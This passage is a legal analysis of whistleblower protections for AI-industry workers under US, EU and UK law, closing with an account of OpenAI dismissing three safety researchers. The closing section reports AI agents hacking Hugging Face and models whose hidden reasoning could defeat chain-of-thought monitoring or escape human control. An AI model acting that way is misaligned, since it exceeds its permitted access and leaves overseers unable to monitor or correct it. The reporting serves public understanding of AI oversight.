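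Congress may soon remove the exception. The U.S. Senate passed its *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 May, and the House passed its own version on 20 July. Under the House text in the Congressional Record (2026), no executive branch official would have authority to request a reprisal. The House version would also protect former employees who reported before they left, and employees who refuse an order to break a law connected with the contract.

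The House and Senate still had to agree on one text. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that the House bill leaves out contractors to the intelligence agencies. Newsroom America reported that the Senate's version was on the House's agenda for 30 November. If the House accepts that version unchanged, the bill needs only the president's signature.

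### An aviation statute for an AI engineer

Briahna O'Neill was a software manager at Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary developing a self-flying air taxi. She alleges that Wisk fired her after she raised concerns that executives were pushing to reduce testing of flight-critical AI software to meet deadlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the testing, according to a summary of her lawsuit in the OECD's *Whistleblower Sues Boeing's Wisk Over Rushed AI Air Taxi Software Testing*.

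The federal aviation whistleblower law, section 42121 of title 49 (known as AIR21), protects employees who tell their employer or the federal government about a violation of an FAA rule or standard. A report like O'Neill's would fit that description well. The statute does not need a separate provision for AI software, because FAA rules apply to the aircraft and everything that flies it.

It is less clear whether the statute applies to a company like Wisk. AIR21 originally covered airlines and their contractors. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended it in 2020 to companies that hold FAA certificates for designing or building aircraft, along with their contractors and suppliers. A company still developing its first aircraft may not hold such a certificate. If Wisk did not, O'Neill would have to show that it was a contractor or supplier to a company that did, and Boeing's ownership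 of Wisk might not be enough.

An employee must also file an AIR21 complaint within 90 days. O'Neill sued in Santa Clara, California, where a claim under state law may be easier. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of federal regulations, and the aircraft inspector in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* won the right to sue on very similar facts.

AIR21 could protect staff at an AI company that supplies software to a certified aircraft maker, but it does not protect a chatbot developer's staff, because no comparable set of federal safety rules applies to chatbots.

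### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill now before Congress would create a federal whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the Act in a long line of federal laws that each protect whistleblowers in a single industry.

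The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no computing or revenue threshold, and "employer" means almost any person or business that pays someone for work. The bill could therefore apply to a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients as well as to the company that built the model. It excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. That exclusion could cause disputes because many ordinary products now contain a language model.

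The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect two kinds of report. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the current state of the art. An engineer who warned that her company was guarding its model weights poorly could be protected even if nobody had tried to steal them.

The second concerns an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

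That standard would help the evaluation lead far more than SB 53 does. The federal bill does not require a risk of more than 50 casualties, and it does not exclude cyberattacks directed by a human. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read the standard as requiring a catastrophe. She would still need more than a general fear of AI. Her failed test involved a particular model and a particular kind of harm, which should make the danger specific, but she might need other evidence to show that it was substantial.

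The wording about a failure to respond is more troublesome. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, call it unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself with even a cosmetic response. This somewhat overstates the burden. The bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that the conduct she reports is an AI violation, so she could have a claim even if she is wrong about the response.

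But the wording creates a difficulty for the first person to raise an alarm. When the evaluation lead writes to the vice president, the company may not yet have had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure for her to report. She would be safer if she wrote that the company was going ahead with the release despite the result. Protection under a law meant to encourage early warnings should not depend on how she phrases her report, and the simplest solution is to delete the words, as Gitau and colleagues propose. LawAI takes a more favourable view of the bill as a whole, mainly because the bill protects reports of danger even when the employer has broken no law.

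The bill also leaves a gap where state law requires more of companies than federal law does. An employee who reports that her company violated SB 53 by breaking its published safety framework has not reported a breach of federal law, so she would have to show that the breach was also dangerous or rely on California's own statutes. The bill also does not expressly protect an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal.

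Workers could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member of Congress. As in California, the list leaves out journalists and the public. Employees of outside evaluators are also in a weak position because, as Gitau and colleagues note, these organisations often test models under an unpaid partnership, so their researchers are neither employees nor contractors of the AI company.

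### Complaints and remedies under the bill

Under the bill, a dismissed worker would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay was not due to her bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill borrows its rules of proof from AIR21, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. She would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

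Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the time limit as six years, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. A worker must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and the bill sends those complaints through AIR21's procedures, which include a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress clarifies this, a worker who waits a year to file could lose her claim.

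A worker who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The Labor Department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. The bill would also prevent employers from using contracts, including arbitration agreements, to take these rights away. It sets no separate fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, because a few years of double pay is a trivial sum for a large AI developer.

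### Three attempts to pass it

The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. But more than a year later, the bill had not reached a vote.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the 2025 text already covered independent contractors. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a separate House plan for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department, which has its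 own provisions for protected disclosures.

In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still arguing at the start of December over what to add to the defence bill, particularly on AI chip exports.

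Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Three of the original six Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority will not necessarily end the bill's chances.

### The FRONTIER Act and state law

Congress is also considering federal safety rules for the most powerful models, which could change what state whistleblower laws protect. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its table of contents includes whistleblower protections, transparency and independent verification. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

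The safety rules are in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

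The June draft would also have preempted state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would have left in place general state laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights.

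California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive preemption of this kind because they are general employment laws. SB 53's whistleblower sections would be at greater risk because they apply only to frontier developers. Preemption could also indirectly narrow the protection section 1102.5 provides, which could be just as important. If Congress blocked SB 53 without replacing it, an employee who reported that her company had broken its safety framework would often no longer be reporting a violation of law.

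But if Congress replaced SB 53 with similar federal duties, she could still use section 1102.5, which covers federal as well as state law. If Grassley's bill also passed, a breach of those duties would count as an "AI violation" under it. The two bills together would therefore protect employees much better than preemption alone.

The FRONTIER Act was still changing at the end of November. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting it to preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, and might go ahead without Obernolte. That version would let California keep stronger rules, but the courts might have to decide whether SB 53's whistleblower protections were stricter than the federal ones.

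## Safety reports protected in the European Union and Britain

The European Union, like California's section 1102.5, mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. Since August 2026, this has included reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. Britain has no comparable AI act, but its whistleblower law protects warnings of danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken.

### How the AI Act came under the Whistleblower Directive

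The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. It covers breaches of EU law in the fields listed in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which include product safety, consumer protection, personal data and network security, but not AI as such. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, adds that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them.

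The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the two laws for potential whistleblowers, give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

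Article 87 began to apply on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. In July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending text on EUR-Lex does not change Article 87, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still lists 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

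The postponement still narrows what employees can report, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply to it. Software that screens job applicants is usually a high-risk system, but an engineer who finds that her company has skipped the AI Act's risk controls for such software may have no breach of the Act to report until December 2027. Developers also have until August 2027 to make general-purpose models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

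An employee who was dismissed before August 2026 for reporting a breach of the AI Act has a weaker claim. The European Commission said in November 2025 that the Directive would protect such reports only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group founded by Koch that supports AI company insiders, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already protected them because the AI Act is a product safety law.

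An employee of a private company normally has to sue under her own country's law, because a directive is addressed to governments. All 27 member states have passed whistleblower laws, but none fully complies with the Directive, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might also be slow to add the AI Act to those laws. Where a country has not added it, a company could argue that national law does not yet protect reports of AI Act violations. The employee could reply that Article 87 of the Act is part of a regulation, which takes effect without national legislation, and that the court should interpret the older national law to match it.

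Some countries protect more than the Directive requires. Ireland's whistleblower act, for example, also covers danger to health or safety.

### Who may report, and to whom

The Directive protects people who report breaches they learned of through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers, former staff and job applicants. It also prohibits retaliation against their colleagues and relatives, and against anyone who helped them report.

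The Directive protects staff of outside evaluators much better than California law does. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and they can report breaches at an organisation they deal with through their work. It also prohibits ending a services contract early as retaliation, so an AI company may not cancel a testing firm's contract because one of the firm's testers went to a regulator.

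To be protected, a person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information she reported was true and that the Directive covered it. She can report a reasonable suspicion about a breach that has happened or is "very likely to occur". She can also report conduct that stays within the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose.

An employee may report internally, to a public authority or, under stricter conditions, to the public. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the employee what they are doing about it within three months after that. She can skip the internal channel and go straight to the national authority, which must normally tell her what it is doing within three months, or six in justified cases.

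The law protects a public disclosure in any of these situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that there may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because the company might destroy evidence.

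Koivula and Koch write that an unanswered internal report is enough to justify going public. The Directive itself requires a report to an authority as well, unless one of the other two conditions applies. California's statutes, by contrast, do not list the press or the public as recipients.

Trade secrets are also less of an obstacle to reporting than under section 1102.5. A person who meets the Directive's conditions may disclose them if she has reasonable grounds to believe that disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. The Directive does not override the rules on classified information or lawyer-client confidentiality.

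### The employer has to justify the dismissal

Article 21(5) of the Directive is probably its most valuable protection for a dismissed employee. She has to prove that she made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, such as losing her job. The court must then presume that the employer acted because of the report, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

Unlike most American whistleblowers, the dismissed employee does not have to prove that anyone involved in the decision knew about her report. This helps her a great deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about who knew what.

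The phrase "duly justified grounds" is rather vague. Suppose a company proves that an engineer had missed deadlines for months, but her manager was also furious about her safety report. The company could argue that the missed deadlines justified the dismissal regardless of her manager's anger. But Recital 93 in the Directive's preamble, as quoted in Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed*, requires the employer to show that its action was "not linked in any way to the reporting". On that reading, the engineer would win even if her report was only a minor reason for the dismissal.

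The network wants national laws to require clear and convincing evidence that the employer would have made the same decision without the report, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. The company would need stronger proof, but it could still win if the report had played some part in the decision. The recital's wording is better for employees on that point, although a recital only guides how courts interpret the binding text.

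The Commission is now evaluating the Directive. Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* expects the Commission's report by the end of 2026 and says it could lead to a revision. *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, by the EESC, an EU advisory committee, notes that many of the people the committee consulted consider the scope of protection too narrow.

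### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to such a developer can use it, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

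The office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI, which gave the office some advice on drafting the policies, says that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying information.

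The tool does not cover every AI system. Under the July amendments, the AI Office supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise much of the rest, and CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* notes that the right channel depends on both the system and the rule at issue. Employees also need to choose the right form, because the AI Office runs a separate complaints tool that requires people to identify themselves, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

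The tool protects an employee's identity, but if the company works out who she is, she needs national law to get her job back. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened, thought that a report to a national authority would probably bring the strongest protection. The Directive treats reports to EU bodies the same way, so the difference should be small wherever national law follows it properly.

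Employees in California can also use the tool, but AIWI points out that EU law does not protect them from retaliation. California law may not protect them either, because SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient of reports and section 1102.5 concerns breaches of American law. AIWI suggests that some might qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if their company misled shareholders, though the Dodd-Frank Act would require them to report to the SEC as well.

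In 2025 AIWI said the AI Office had yet to prove that it could enforce the Act. The office has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

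### What British law protects

Britain passed its whistleblower law, the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, after a series of scandals and disasters in the 1980s and 1990s. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), staff had often known about serious problems but been too afraid to speak up. The act added a new part to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*.

Section 43B of the 1996 Act defines a "qualifying disclosure". The worker must disclose information, so a vague complaint may not be enough. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to health or safety, and environmental damage, according to *protected disclosure*, a glossary entry from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator.

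British law lists danger to health or safety separately from breaches of law, so a worker does not have to identify a law that her employer has broken. The danger can be to a single person, which is far below the threshold in California's SB 53. In 2013 Parliament added the public interest test and removed the good faith requirement, so a worker who dislikes her manager can still be protected.

Workers usually report to their employer, and telling a manager normally counts. They can also go to a regulator that the government has approved for the subject, if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true. Disclosures to the press must meet further conditions. For example, the worker must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must have been reasonable in the circumstances.

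The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list in section 43B. This does little for AI safety staff, who can already rely on the health and safety category.

### Detriment and dismissal in Britain

British law treats dismissal separately from other kinds of retaliation. Section 47B protects workers from any "detriment", such as a demotion or a smaller bonus, because of a protected disclosure. A "worker" can be an agency worker or a contractor who does the work personally, but generally not somebody who runs a business with the AI company as a client. The Directive also covers the self-employed.

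Section 103A covers dismissal and protects only employees. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the protected disclosure was the only or main reason for it, so the employment tribunal does not consider whether the employer acted reasonably. An employee can bring this claim even if she had only just started the job.

Section 47B requires only that the disclosure materially influenced the employer's treatment of the worker. Section 103A, which an employee usually has to use when she claims against her employer over a dismissal, requires that the disclosure be the main reason for the dismissal. A company may therefore be liable if it cuts an engineer's bonus partly because of her safety report, but may not be if it dismisses her mainly for poor work and partly because of the report.

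### The evaluation lead in Europe

Suppose the evaluation lead from the worked example works in an EU country that protects only what the Directive requires. Her failed test is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. Article 2(8), in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts most research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

She has a better argument about the planned release. If the model has systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce that risk, and releasing the model without addressing the failed test could break this duty. The company could reply, as in California, that it had not yet released the model, but this argument is much weaker in the EU because the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen. It also does not matter that a human would direct the cyberattack, which is her main difficulty under SB 53. Her position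 would be less certain if the company planned to use the model only internally. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that come only from internal use.

Writing to the vice president was enough to protect her under California's section 1102.5, but it may not be enough under the Directive. The Directive protects internal reports made through the channels and procedures it describes, and the company could argue that an email to an executive was not one of them. She would be safer if she also sent the report to the company's official channel.

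If her report is protected, she benefits from the presumption in Article 21(5), and the company would have to prove that her performance justified the dismissal. The doubt about what the chief executive knew would therefore hurt her less than in an American court.

In London, the email to the vice president would count as a disclosure to her employer. She would need to show only that she reasonably believed the release was likely to endanger somebody's health or safety, even if it broke no law. A test result showing that the model could help attackers shut down hospital systems would support that belief, particularly if she explained in her email how patients could be harmed. If the model mainly helped criminals steal money, she could instead argue that its release made a crime likely, since section 43B also covers crimes committed by people other than the employer. A tribunal might find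 that argument too speculative.

Even if the tribunal decided that her report was not protected, she could still claim ordinary unfair dismissal, whereas in California she would usually have no claim. She would need to have worked at the company for two years, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. The company would have to prove that it dismissed her for a fair reason, such as poor performance, and the tribunal would consider whether it had acted reasonably.

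## Proving that the report caused the dismissal

A worker whose report is protected still has to connect it to her dismissal. Managers rarely record a safety report as the reason for a dismissal, and most employees have missed a deadline or broken a minor rule that the company can cite instead. The outcome of a case often depends on how strong a connection the statute requires and who has to prove it.

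### Three tests of causation

American courts use three main tests, listed here from the easiest for the worker to the hardest:

- **Contributing factor:** the report played some part in the decision, even beside lawful reasons. Section 1102.5, SB 53, Sarbanes-Oxley and the two federal contractor statutes use this test.
- **Motivating factor:** the report was one of the reasons that actually moved the employer to act. For wrongful discharge against public policy, California requires a *substantial* motivating reason.
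- **But-for cause:** the worker would have kept her job if she had not made the report. The Supreme Court applies this test to retaliation claims under the main federal discrimination statute, and many federal courts apply it to the Dodd-Frank Act and the False Claims Act.

Even a but-for cause does not have to be the only cause. Suppose the vice president in the worked example was already annoyed with the evaluation lead over two late projects. If her warning about the failed test made him decide to dismiss her, she passes all three causation tests. If he had already decided to dismiss her and the warning only made him slightly more eager, it may have been a contributing factor but was not a but-for cause.

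The choice of statute can therefore matter as much as the facts. An employee who reports fraud to the SEC can seek double back pay under Dodd-Frank and has longer to sue, but she may have to prove a closer link between her report and her dismissal than she would under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### The two steps in section 1102.6

California's legislature set out the test for section 1102.5 claims in section 1102.6 in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The worker must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. If she does, the employer can still win with the same-decision defence. It must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

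The second step involves much the same question as the but-for test, whether the worker would have lost her job without the report. Here the employer has to prove that she would have, and by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that it is highly probable. Courts do not put percentages on these standards, but as a rough illustration, suppose jurors think it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She loses under a but-for test, though she should win under section 1102.6, because 60% is well short of highly probable.

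### *Lawson v. PPG*

For almost two decades, some California courts ignored section 1102.6 and used a test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 discrimination case. Under that test, the worker first presents a basic case of retaliation, and the employer then states a lawful reason for the dismissal. Finally, the worker must prove that this reason is a pretext.

Wallen Lawson lost his case at that last stage. He stocked and promoted paint in Lowe's stores for the manufacturer PPG, which judged him on sales and on "market walks", visits during which managers watched him work. He said his supervisor, Clarence Moore, ordered him to tint slow-selling paint in colours nobody had requested, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would avoid buying it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and told Moore he would not do it. PPG investigated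 and eventually told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later Moore and his own supervisor recommended dismissing Lawson for poor performance, and PPG did so.

A federal judge ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson had too little evidence that the performance reason was a pretext. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, then asked the California Supreme Court which test applied. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous court that section 1102.6 applied. An employer can have a genuine lawful reason and a retaliatory one at the same time. The *McDonnell Douglas* test is meant to identify a single true reason, so it does not suit a statute under which the report need only have contributed to the dismissal.

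PPG argued that judges should at least use the older test to decide which cases go to trial, since otherwise too many meritless claims would reach trial. Kruger replied that, just to get a trial, a worker would then have to show that retaliation was in effect the only factor. Employers can still use the same-decision defence to end a case early if their evidence is strong enough.

The ruling left open whether PPG had retaliated. According to National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back in February 2022 for the trial court to apply the correct test. Lawson had often missed his sales targets, which supported PPG's case. But Moore oversaw the market walks after Lawson refused his order, which gave a jury reason to doubt the scores.

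AI companies often say that they dismissed a whistleblower for poor performance. After *Lawson*, a California employee can concede that she missed deadlines and still win if her report contributed to her dismissal and the company cannot prove that it would have dismissed her for the missed deadlines alone.

### Reprisals within 90 days

Since January 2024, section 98.6 of the California Labor Code, as amended by SB 497, has also required courts to presume in a worker's favour if the employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of her protected activity. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a lawful reason.

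The presumption is most useful to a worker who has little evidence beyond the dates. It appears in section 98.6, not in section 1102.5 or 1102.6, but section 98.6 also covers conduct protected by the chapter that contains those two sections. A dismissed employee would be wise to sue under both section 98.6 and section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in a different chapter, so a warning that only SB 53 protects may not trigger the presumption.

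A company can still be liable if it dismisses the worker on day 91 or later, when the presumption no longer applies. She then has to prove that her report caused the dismissal, and clear signs that a manager was waiting for the period to end would be good evidence of that.

### *Murray v. UBS*

Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same two steps as section 1102.6. Trevor Murray's case shows how much can depend on the exact wording of the jury instructions. Murray was a research strategist at UBS Securities. SEC rules required his published research to be independent, but he said that leaders of a trading desk pressed him to make it more favourable to their business, and he told his supervisor. UBS dismissed him in February 2012 and said it was cutting staff.

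The jury found for Murray, who won $903,300 in damages ($653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm) and nearly $1.77 million in legal fees and costs, according to Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation, Part One*. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

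The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) explains that intent still matters, but only in the sense that the employer must have treated the worker worse because of her report. The employer need not have felt any hostility towards her. The same firm notes that about a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes use this standard.

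An AI company could easily dismiss someone without hostility. A vice president might admire the evaluation lead and still remove her because the release team finds it hard to work with someone who keeps reporting failed tests. If she had reported fraud at a listed company, that reason would be enough under *Murray*. It should be enough in California too, although Kruger wrote in *Lawson* that section 1102.6 requires "retaliatory intent". Kruger used the phrase while explaining that a worker can succeed by showing that one of the employer's reasons was retaliatory, even if the others were lawful. Nothing in the opinion requires hostility, though a company might argue otherwise.

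In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again, by two votes to one, and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that a report was a contributing factor if it ["tended to affect in any way"] UBS's decision (also quoted in Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*). The majority thought this was too loose, because jurors might have held UBS liable on the ground that reports like Murray's tend to lead to dismissal, without finding that his reports actually contributed to his dismissal.

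In *Lawson*, however, the California Supreme Court cited a Ninth Circuit definition with almost the same wording. California courts may therefore still accept the phrase over which Murray lost his verdict in New York. The phrase probably makes a difference in few cases, but because of it Murray faced a new trial thirteen years after his dismissal.

### How workers prove pretext

A California whistleblower no longer has to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext, but doing so is still one of the best ways to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. If jurors conclude that the company lied about its reason, they may infer that it was hiding an unlawful one. Proof of pretext also weakens the same-decision defence, in which the company argues that it would have dismissed her anyway, because a false reason could not have led to the dismissal.

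Workers usually start with the time between the report and the dismissal. Attaullah Baig's case against Meta, for example, involves a gap of less than two months. A short gap is more persuasive if the employee's reviews were good until she made the report, and less persuasive if the company had already started to discipline her or if something else that happened in between could explain the dismissal.

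If the evaluation lead's dismissal letter cites poor performance, but the company's lawyers later say her position was redundant, jurors may also reasonably wonder whether either reason is true. Adding detail to the original reason is less suspicious than changing it, because companies often say little at first to protect an employee's privacy.

Unequal treatment is often stronger evidence, but it is harder to obtain. The worker looks for colleagues who did much the same thing, had made no protected report and kept their jobs. Their situations have to be similar to the worker's, so an engineer who sent a harmless email to a friend is a poor comparison for one who sent out the design of an unreleased model.

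Finally, a company may have departed from its own procedures. It might have skipped the warnings it normally gives, failed to interview the employee, or taken the decision away from the manager who would usually make it. Such departures can have innocent explanations, including urgency, so they are more persuasive alongside other evidence.

If a company fires an engineer because it sincerely but mistakenly believes she leaked a secret, that reason is not a pretext. She would need other evidence that her safety report influenced the decision, perhaps by making managers quicker to suspect her.

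### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had worked on AI safety for years. They say OpenAI fired them for safety advocacy and for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

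Much of the dispute concerns a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers read this text for signs that the model is misbehaving. Balesni and Korbak were lead authors of a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve researchers' ability to do this, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

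*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, describes how Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research at the time, then drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, to whom he sent a version without company secrets.

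Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had let METR investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and METR hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says he raised concerns inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. He messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique in the design of OpenAI's Astra model made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous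 meetings and dismissed them.

Their accounts of those meetings differ:

- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He understood this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Korbak says OpenAI told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of internal warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
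- Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had needed the access for earlier work and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she says, and reported it immediately.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told OpenAI's safety committees that they had kept to "the working norms of the time". Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

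OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR the three had violated policies more than once. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information.

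### Did the law protect what they did?

The researchers would struggle to show that their conversations with METR and Greenblatt were protected, because neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers reports to private evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because of how he talked to METR, it may have acted lawfully under those statutes, even if the conversations were part of his job and he revealed no secrets.

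Their internal warnings are more likely to qualify as protected reports. Korbak's managers and the executive whom Balesni approached would normally have had the authority to receive such a report. Both researchers would probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since they assessed whether OpenAI could keep control of its models. A warning that Astra's hidden reasoning could let it escape human control might meet the act's standard for a catastrophic danger. Balesni's public statement that AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone is probably too general to meet that standard.

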